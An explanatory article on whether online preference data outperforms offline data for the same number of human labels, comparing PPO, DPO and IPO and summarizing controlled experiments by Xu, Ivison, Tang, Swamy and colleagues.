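# When online preference data beats offline data for the same number of labels

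## What is online preference data, and what does an equal labeling budget hold fixed?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model such as a chatbot. By then the model has learned to predict text and has been trained to imitate sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is the starting model, or SFT model. Developers then show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they think is better, and adjust the model to give more responses like the preferred ones. They use comparisons because, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

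A developer can pay for all the human judgments before training starts (offline data), or pay for them in batches during training, on responses the model has just produced (online data). Researchers also use "online" for a cheaper method in which the model keeps producing new responses but no person judges them. Claims that online data works better are hard to compare without knowing which meaning each study uses and what it held equal.

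### From a comparison to a score

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*, written π. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. A *preference label* is one judgment that, for prompt x, response y_w (the winner) beat response y_l (the loser). People can disagree on these judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the contractors who labeled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

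The usual mathematical model of a label therefore leaves room for chance. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

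Developers can't observe the hidden scores, so they estimate them with a *reward model*, usually a copy of the starting model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts this model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labeled pairs.

The developer then wants a policy whose responses score well, with a brake:

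$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL penalty discourages the policy π from moving far from the starting model, π_ref. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy moves away, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

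### What PPO, DPO and IPO do

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is one way to pursue this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for general reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored better than expected and lowers the rest. It makes several passes over the batch, then has the updated policy write a new one. A clipping rule keeps each update small. At a typical setting, moving a token's probability more than 20% from its value when the policy wrote the batch brings no further benefit. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Their reward model learned from human rankings on 33,000 prompts, while the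 PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact: the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by a normalizing term Z(x). Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) sums over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss with the policy itself in the reward model's place:

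$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\, \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

D is the set of labeled pairs, π_θ is the policy with trainable weights θ, π_ref is the frozen starting model, and β is the same constant that weighted the KL penalty. The score s_θ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the starting model did. A training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the loser has the higher implicit reward.

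With β = 0.1, a policy that implies a 73% chance that the winner is preferred must have shifted the odds between winner and loser by a factor of about 22,000. A response's probability is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens, so small changes per token can produce a shift this large. Yet with one label per pair, the loss keeps falling however large the factor becomes.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a closely related method that sets a point at which the gap between log-ratios should stop growing. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes IPO as taking the same gap, without β, and penalizing its squared distance from a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ controls the strength of regularization. A gap that exceeds the target is penalized as much as one that falls short by the same amount.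 According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), IPO was meant to reduce the overfitting of methods that rely on Bradley-Terry.

The DPO and IPO formulas can be applied to labeled pairs from any source, including an old dataset or new samples from the current policy. PPO needs responses from the current policy or a very recent one. A comparison between PPO and ordinary DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and how recent the samples are, and its result alone cannot show how much each contributed.

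### Three arrangements that share two names

In *offline training*, the developer buys all the labels and trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. In the DPO recipe, the starting model generates the responses, though Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models.

*Online sampling with a fixed reward model* starts with the same labels and uses them to train a reward model. The policy then writes new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them. These scores are *proxy labels*, and producing them takes computing time but no further human effort.

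*Fresh labeling* means collecting new labels during training, on responses from the current policy or a recent one. A *round* is one cycle of sampling, labeling and updating. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat this cycle indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies.

Online sampling with a fixed reward model adds no human information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. Suppose the policy drifts toward long answers full of bullet points and the labelers only ever saw short paragraphs. The reward model will still score the bullet points, by extrapolation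 from the paragraphs. A fresh label would replace the extrapolation with an actual judgment. (Swamy and colleagues also note that the two-stage method often beats offline training anyway, which is the puzzle their paper tries to solve.)

Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, which obscures this difference. Calandriello and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a learned reward model online. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call the same arrangement "offline RLHF". Their procedure collects every label on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy on its own current samples, scored by that reward model. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and, for simplicity, counts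 a reward model's output as live feedback. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use the words to describe how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights, while the reward model or answer checker stays fixed. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves "online" for algorithms that can query the source of preferences again during training.

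"On-policy" also has more than one meaning. Strictly, on-policy responses come from the policy being trained, and off-policy responses come from another model or a much older version. Lambert notes that people who buy preference data use the word more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) distinguishes two complaints about the standard datasets, that nobody updates the labels and that the responses often come from a different model.

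### Spending 12,000 labels

Suppose a developer has a budget of 12,000 human judgments, each comparing one pair of responses. These are *gold labels*, meaning labels from the source treated as the truth. In many studies that source is a large reward model used in place of people. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro and sampled each simulated choice using Bradley-Terry probabilities.

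The comparison below assumes that the versions with a reward model train for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, the default in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), for a total of 128,000 proxy-labeled pairs. It also assumes that fresh labeling takes four rounds of 3,000 labels. Fresh labeling appears twice because the developer can train the policy directly on the new labels or use them to update a reward model that labels many more pairs.

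| Arrangement | Gold labels | Proxy labels | Responses generated | Rounds of gold labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training | 12,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 1 |
| Online sampling, fixed reward model | 12,000 | 128,000 | 280,000 | 1 |
| Fresh labeling, direct training | 12,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 4 |
| Fresh labeling, reward model updated each round | 12,000 | 128,000 | 280,000 | 4 |

Every row uses the same number of human judgments, but the rows are not matched on other measures. With a fixed reward model, the policy trains on more than ten times as many pairs as in offline training, and the developer generates nearly twelve times as many responses.

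Equalizing the number of gradient steps (updates to the policy) creates a new problem. One pass over 12,000 pairs takes 375 steps, so an offline run of 4,000 steps goes through the same pairs almost eleven times. Repetition can cause overfitting, as Ouyang and colleagues saw in their reward model when they reused the same responses in many separate updates. An online run that received a new gold label for every pair at every step would match the 4,000 steps but use 128,000 gold labels. The extra labels may cost too little to matter if the annotator is another language model, but the comparison would not show what 12,000 human labels can achieve.

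Studies differ in what they equalize. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) fix the number of gold labels and let the number of proxy labels vary, while Tang and colleagues compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model and leave compute out of the comparison. Matching on KL divergence avoids crediting a method just for moving the policy further, but it does not count labels, and two policies equally far from the starting model may have moved in different directions. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* treats compute as the scarce resource, and online sampling uses more of it even though sampling adds nothing to the label count. Two methods that both collect fresh labels can also differ in compute. Asghari and colleagues describe a periodic scheme that restarts the reward model and the policy after each batch of labels and retrains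 them on everything collected so far. With four rounds of 3,000 labels, the reward model would process 30,000 labels, compared with 12,000 for one trained once.

The gold count has to include labels used for initialization, so a method that uses 2,000 labels on a first reward model and 10,000 later has used 12,000. It should also include the labels used to train any reward model borrowed from someone else. Lanchantin and colleagues, who were not studying label costs, scored responses with a ready-made open model, so a label count for their runs would have to include the labels in that model's training data.

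An equal budget also depends on what counts as one label. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36, so 12,000 comparisons could mean 2,000 rankings of four or about 333 rankings of nine. Comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated, and a dataset of 333 prompts covers a much narrower range of inputs than one of 12,000.

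The *data-efficiency gain* summarizes the comparison as the number of labels a baseline needs divided by the number another method needs for the same performance. Performance here usually means *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. If offline training needs 24,000 labels to reach the win rate that fresh labeling reaches with 12,000, the gain is 2. The gain depends on the baseline, and "offline" in a paper's headline may mean either of the arrangements with a single round of labeling.

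The effect of new samples and the effect of new labels on those samples need separate tests. Comparing offline training with online sampling that uses a fixed reward model tests whether new samples help, because both policies rely on the same 12,000 human judgments. Comparing the fixed reward model with one that labelers keep correcting, at the same number of samples and steps, tests whether new labels help. An experiment that goes straight from offline training to fresh labeling with an updated reward model changes both at once, so it can't show which change produced a gain, even a very large one.

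## Does PPO beat DPO when both learn from the same preference labels?

PPO usually beats DPO when both learn from the same preference labels, but by less than the best-known results suggest. Two papers from 2024 compared the algorithms on shared preference datasets, and PPO did better in both. In the better-controlled paper, PPO led by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. Its much larger leads come from programming tasks, where unit tests scored every program the PPO policy wrote, giving it far more ground truth than DPO received.

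### Four tasks with unequal budgets

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found it odd that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO when DPO models often led academic benchmarks. They compared the two methods on two dialogue datasets, using Llama 2 7B, and on two collections of competitive programming problems, using Code Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters.

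| Task | What DPO learned from | Source of PPO's reward | Extra ground truth for PPO? | DPO result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 170,000 human comparisons | Learned reward model | No | 0.611 (evaluator's score) | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF (safety first, then helpfulness) | About 30,000 expert comparisons | Learned reward model | No | 71.8% safe | 99.6% safe |
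| APPS, introductory problems, 34B | Five programs per problem, labeled by unit tests | Unit tests on every sample | Yes | 34.2% solved | 44.4% solved |
| CodeContest, 34B | Correct and incorrect programs from the dataset | Unit tests on every sample | Yes | 0% solved | 22.4% solved |

The dialogue comparisons use nearly equal label budgets, since PPO's additional samples received only proxy labels. The HH-RLHF scores come from a separate reward model that was not used in training. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO more often, 45 to 29.

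On SafeRLHF the gap is too large to be chance. Both policies in the table started from a model that Xu and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses. (Their own summary table credits DPO with 95.8% safety, but that run discarded every pair whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe, while the PPO run beside it kept them.)

PPO and DPO did not have equal label budgets in the coding experiments. On APPS, PPO trained for 16 epochs, and each new program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. DPO had five programs per problem from the base model, plus a correct solution from the dataset when all five failed. PPO on code therefore got fresh labels from a source that was nearly free and nearly perfect. DPO's score of zero on CodeContest looks like a training failure rather than a shortage of labels, because the starting model already solved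 15.2% of the problems and the DPO policy wrote meaningless fragments.

PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch of 64 samples, the basic version solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the starting model's 38.6%. Xu and colleagues then made three changes:

- Normalizing the advantages, which means rescaling each batch's better-or-worse-than-expected scores to a common spread, brought the figure to 38.1%.
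- A larger batch (512 by default) brought it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its weights, brought it to 44.4%.

These settings changed PPO's score by 26 points, while the gap between tuned PPO and DPO was 10 points. On HH-RLHF, the basic version of PPO already scored 0.706, so tuning explains little of PPO's lead there.

### A response the data never mentions

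Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a flaw in principle, and they illustrate it with three responses. The starting model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 0. The dataset holds a single label, y₁ beats y₂. Call the trained policy's probabilities for those two responses a and b. The starting model's equal probabilities cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

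This reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any positive a. The sensible policy (1, 0, 0) minimizes the loss, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which puts 90% of its probability on y₃, a response that nobody labeled and that doesn't appear in the loss.

PPO's objective does include it, through the KL penalty, which averages over everything the policy might write. For the second policy, that average contains the term 0.9 · log(0.9/0), which is infinite, so no finite reward could offset it. PPO therefore ends at (1, 0, 0). Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy a reward model plus PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimize the DPO loss.

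PPO's protection in the example depends heavily on the starting model giving y₃ zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability. Suppose the starting model gave y₃ 1% and split the rest evenly. With β = 0.1, the bad policy's KL penalty would be only 0.32 larger than the good one's, and if the reward model overrated y₃ by about 0.35, the bad policy would score higher under PPO's objective too. The protection is much stronger for a long response that the starting model would almost never write.

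The example also shows a policy that the DPO loss allows, but training may not produce it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise y₁'s score, lower y₂'s and leave y₃'s unchanged, so y₃'s probability would fall. But neural networks share weights between responses, so training on y₁ and y₂ can also change y₃'s score and raise its probability. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on 8 prompts and 8 responses, and in one case DPO raised an unlabeled response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabeled responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO away from them.

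Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that with one label per pair, the exact minimizers of the DPO loss don't depend on the starting model for any β. In practice, early stopping and similar constraints keep the policy closer to the starting model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* how a policy trained with DPO can improve on the starting model on a labeled pair and still prefer the wrong response. For example, if the starting model favored the loser 99 to 1, a policy that favors it 60 to 40 has a lower loss than the starting model.

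### A smaller lead on equal labels

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the cleaner comparison by training Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with both methods on five preference datasets. They cut four of the datasets to 60,908 comparisons each and used 20,465 from the fifth, Chatbot Arena. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset, so PPO received no extra ground truth. The researchers used unit tests to grade the finished models on coding, but not to provide reward during training.

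| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average (points) | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Overall | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

Coding is the only skill on which PPO led with every dataset. PPO's safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. The safety score was 91.8 before preference training, and training on that data lowered it to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models more often worked through math problems step by step, which may account for part of the reasoning gain.

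The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. With DPO and the same number of pairs, switching from StackExchange votes to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities, raised the overall score from 56.7 to 61.0. That gain is six times PPO's average lead over DPO. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave about the same score as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 (58.0 against 58.1). The pair counts somewhat understate how much labeling went into HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, because each of their pairs carries several separate ratings. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect on HH-RLHF, where PPO trained on a narrower subset of the labels scored 0.602, slightly below DPO trained on all of them.

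Giving PPO more labels didn't reliably help either. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as before, and the policy's overall score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Using a 70B reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels raised the score to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 53% to 58%. So extra computing power can somewhat improve a PPO policy without more labels, although the gain outside math was marginal.

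### What newer comparisons change

Both 2024 papers worked mainly with Llama 2 models. More recent work supports a lead for PPO-style training only under certain conditions.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the better method depends on whether the policy or the reward model is more limited. With unlimited data, they predict that the two-stage method has the advantage when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy is too limited to represent the ideal one. DPO has the advantage when the policy is capable but the reward model is too limited. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) fit both predictions, though they compared the two-stage method with an online form of DPO and did not give both methods the same number of labels. In the runs with a strong reward model, the judge itself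 supplied the reward, so the two-stage method received the true reward for every sample.

A separate experiment by Shi and colleagues is closer to an equal-budget test. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and compared how well each had learned the preferences. The fewer the labels, the better the reward model did relative to DPO. They argue that a reward model only has to score a finished response, while DPO must turn that score into a choice at every token, which also depends on the starting model's token probabilities. If the true reward depends on only a few features, a reward model can take advantage of that, but DPO largely can't. A developer with few labels might therefore benefit from a reward model even before the policy generates any new samples.

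*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models using shared code. The online method was a variant of GRPO, which resembles PPO but scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. At 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for plain fine-tuning on the reference solutions. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, and on a harder math benchmark the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li ran no online method at 3B or 7B. GRPO on GSM8K usually takes its reward from the answer key. If Li did the same, the methods did not have equal label budgets, which is also the problem with using unit tests. The study is stronger evidence that the ranking of methods is unstable than that online training is better.

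### Why this is a poor test of online data

Besides giving the policy newer samples, replacing DPO with PPO changes at least three things:

- **The loss.** PPO penalizes drift on whatever the policy writes, while DPO's loss covers only the stored pairs.
- **The optimizer.** Ivison and colleagues gave DPO three passes over its data with β = 0.01, and PPO one pass over its prompts with β = 0.05 and an extra network to estimate expected reward.
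- **The reward model.** PPO has a separate network that can generalize from the labels differently, and it can be much larger than the policy.

A win for PPO could come from any of these or from the newer samples. Hu and colleagues object that much of the case for online training rests on beating DPO or its close relatives, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap. After correction for response length, their offline loss had a win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 16.7% for DPO. Li reports, however, that none of the variants in a 20-method comparison beat standard DPO by a statistically significant margin.

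Xu and colleagues' experiments with *iterative* DPO separate some of the causes of PPO's lead. This method keeps the DPO loss, but in each round the policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the newly trained policy starts the next round. On HH-RLHF it scored 0.678, compared with 0.611 for ordinary DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Adding new samples and a reward model therefore closed 63% of the gap on that measure, with no additional human labels. Human raters preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38 to 33.

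On SafeRLHF, new samples improved DPO's safety but left its helpfulness slightly worse. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% safety after one round and 99.7% after two, level with PPO. Its helpfulness score stayed near −3, compared with −1.6 for ordinary DPO from the same starting model and +4.5 for PPO. On APPS, iterative DPO finished below its starting model at every model size, even with unit tests providing the labels. However, the programs came from the base model and some of the winners came from the dataset, which weakens this result as evidence against fresh samples.

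The starting model matters too. A 13B model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems when training started from the pretrained model, and 12.8% when it started from a model already fine-tuned for the task, whose outputs were closer to the preference data. With PPO, the same change raised the score from 13.8% to 15.1%, so PPO's lead fell from nearly 14 points to about 2, even though PPO still had the unit tests. Much of DPO's deficit there came from a mismatch between the model and its data. Isolating the value of new samples requires experiments that keep the loss fixed and change only where the responses come from.

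## Why does sampling from the current model help when no human labels are added?

Two groups of researchers have kept the loss fixed and changed only the training pairs. In both sets of experiments, a policy trained on its own samples, scored by a reward model, usually beat a policy trained directly on the labels used to train that reward model. This appears to be because a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy trained on the same labels, and because sampling from the current policy means the reward model scores responses that policy is likely to write. Researchers still disagree about why the reward model generalizes better.

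### One loss, two sources of pairs

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used IPO in both arms of their experiment. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chat Arena (the Chatbot Arena of the previous section). For each task they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, a kind of reward model that takes both responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. They then relabeled every pair with this model and treated its labels as gold.

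The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the gold-labeled pairs. The online arm used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the preference model chose between them, and an IPO step updated the policy on the result. Over 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, the policy trained on about 128,000 proxy-labeled pairs with no new gold labels.

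Both arms started from a model that had learned to imitate both responses of every pair in the four datasets. The stored responses were therefore close to what that model would write, which probably made the offline arm perform better than it would have with responses from unrelated models.

Tang and colleagues measured performance by having the 11B model compare each policy's responses on 2,048 training prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with labels from the 11B model. They tuned the offline arm more, trying three learning rates, three regularization strengths and runs of up to 20,000 steps. For the online arm, they used one configuration from earlier work on summarization.

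At equal KL divergence from the starting model, policies trained with online sampling still generally had higher win rates than those trained offline, and the best online policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, because training continued to optimize an imperfect proxy for the gold preferences.

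### The same pairs in a different order

Better coverage is an obvious explanation, because the online policy trains on many responses that the stored dataset doesn't contain. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run with its proxy label, shuffled the pairs, and used them as an offline dataset. The shuffling was necessary because training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the same updates and reproduce the online run.

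Except on Chat Arena, the shuffled pairs trained a policy little better than the original dataset did. That rules out several explanations at once. The shuffled run had the same responses as the online run, the same proxy labels and the same number of pairs, so none of these can account for the online run's lead. What shuffling destroyed was the match between each pair and the policy training on it. A shuffled run can open with responses from step 3,900, which the starting model would rarely write, and close with responses from step 50, which the policy has long since moved past. (A little shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.)

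On Chat Arena the shuffled pairs came close to the online result, so coverage may be enough for some data. But a developer would still have to do the online run first to get the shuffled pairs.

### Good responses and gold labels, but little progress

Tang and colleagues tested whether mediocre responses had held back the offline policy. They had the final policy from the online run, which had a high win rate, write two new responses to each prompt, and the 11B gold model labeled the pairs. They then trained the starting model on these pairs offline for 20,000 steps, at several learning rates. It improved slightly, but its win rate stayed low.

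These pairs had better responses than the original dataset, and new gold labels, yet the starting model learned little from them. The form of the IPO loss suggests why. The loss controls only the odds between the two responses in a pair. If one response is consistently preferred, then at Tang and colleagues' default regularization strength, the loss reaches its minimum once those odds have shifted by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Suppose the starting model would write each response about once in a billion attempts. Training can shift the odds between them by that factor and leave almost everything the model normally writes unchanged, unless the update also affects other responses through shared weights.

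In theory, IPO should have done better than this. Its exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where μ is the policy that wrote the dataset and p(y ≻ μ | x) is the probability that y beats a response from μ. Tang and colleagues expected from this formula that the trained policy would improve on μ, and it came nowhere near. They suspect the assumption that μ gives every possible response some chance of appearing in the data. A finite sample from a highly trained policy covers only a small part of the possibilities.

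To find out which property of the pairs mattered, they varied who wrote each side, with the gold model labeling every pair.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of training the starting model offline |
|---|---|
| Original dataset (close to the starting model on both sides) | Baseline, and hard to beat |
| Starting model and online policy at step 800 | About as good; the better choice varied by dataset |
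| Online policy at step 800 and at step 4,000 | Worse |
| Online policy at step 4,000, both sides | Slight improvement on the starting model |

The pairs worked when at least one response came from the starting model or something close to it. A bigger contrast between the two responses didn't help, and neither did higher quality. So new gold labels are not enough if the labeled responses are far from the policy in training. If a developer used all 12,000 labels from the earlier example on a much better model's responses, they might help less than labels on the starting model's own responses, at least with this loss and models of this size.

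### A better classifier can be a worse writer

A policy trained with IPO or DPO assigns each response an implicit reward, so it can also serve as a classifier that picks the response with the higher reward. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better responses. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to win rate among the offline runs.

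Tang and colleagues explain that an online policy starts writing different responses as soon as it improves on one batch, so it never has to fit a fixed set. An offline policy can keep improving on its fixed set without writing better responses. Theirs did so partly by lowering the probability of the winning responses and lowering that of the losing ones even more. This reduces the loss but doesn't determine which responses gain the freed probability, a weakness illustrated by the three-response example in the previous section. The winners' probabilities also fell in the online runs, but less steeply.

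The small preference models were better classifiers than the policies. Their training accuracy was about 70% to 90%, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also clearly more accurate on the responses from the online run. Part of this advantage may come from reading both responses together, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do. So the online run had more accurate labels than an offline policy could provide for itself. But with IPO, the shuffled run still did worse than the online run, even though its labels came from the same source.

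### Where the order matters less

IPO trains the policy away from the losing response as well as toward the winning one, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy only on the winner of each pair. Online sampling kept its advantage on two of the three datasets they tested. On Chat Arena, online and offline training performed about equally, with offline slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

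With Best-of-2, unlike in the earlier comparison, the shuffled pairs did about as well as online sampling over the range of KL divergence that training reached. A plausible reason is that Best-of-2 always raises the probability of a good response, even one the policy would rarely write, whereas a contrastive loss can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one falls more. Matching each pair to the current policy may therefore matter mainly for losses like IPO and DPO. Coverage explains more of the gain under Best-of-2.

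Larger policies also depended less on the order. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same small preference model, using smaller batches and fewer steps to save compute. On two of three tasks, the larger policies closed much of the gap between shuffled and online training. The results on Chat Arena were again less clear. Ordinary offline training caught up much more slowly, and the experiments don't show whether it would eventually match online training. All the models were T5 models, so the size at which order stops mattering could be quite different for current models.

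### Sampling creates no new information about preferences

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is itself the key. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained. Their reason is the data processing inequality, described in the first section. Applied to the whole chain from gold labels to reward model to policy, it gives

$$I(\text{preferences};\ \text{policy}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\ \text{gold labels})$$

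Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The policy's samples carry information about the policy, but an offline learner also has the policy. Given a reward model, the learner could in principle compute the best policy without sampling, by working backward from every possible ending. This is infeasible for text, but it shows that samples are a computational tool rather than a source of evidence.

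The inequality limits how much information about preferences a policy can contain, but it doesn't guarantee that a training method will extract all the available information. Two methods with the same labels can therefore perform differently, and explaining the difference requires identifying what information one of them fails to use.

Swamy and colleagues first worked out when nothing is wasted. A policy can score a response by its log-probability, log π(y|x), which makes every policy a reward model of a special kind. Suppose that this kind and ordinary reward models can represent exactly the same set of scoring functions. Leave out the starting model for now, and let an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability out, take the place of the KL penalty. The argument then has three steps:

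1. Offline training finds the policy π̂ whose scores log π̂(y|x) make the labels most probable.
2. Reward-model training maximizes the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so it finds the same scores, r̂(x,y) = log π̂(y|x).
3. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂(x,y)).

Substituting the scores from step 2 gives

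$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x) = \frac{\exp(\log \hat\pi(y|x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\log \hat\pi(y'|x))} = \hat\pi(y|x)$$

since the probabilities in the denominator already sum to 1. The detour through a reward model leads back to the offline policy.

The theorem holds for any number of labels and any coverage, but it requires exact optimization in both stages and matching sets of functions. A second version adds back the starting model and the KL penalty, and also requires the policy class to contain the best of all possible policies. When the labels allow several solutions, as in the three-response example, the equivalence applies to the whole set, and the theorem does not determine which solution training reaches.

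### A controlled comparison with DPO

Swamy and colleagues tested which assumption fails in practice by training open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using about 93,000 human-labeled pairs. The reward models started from the same checkpoint as the policies, with one added layer to output a score, and learned from the same pairs. The online and offline runs then used DPO with identical settings, which they had tuned for offline training.

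For the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. This is online sampling only in a limited sense, because the policy generated all the summaries in one batch before training instead of generating new ones as it trained. Despite the matched settings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from the policy, because the online pairs also differ from the stored ones in the source of their labels and in being the extremes of 25 samples.

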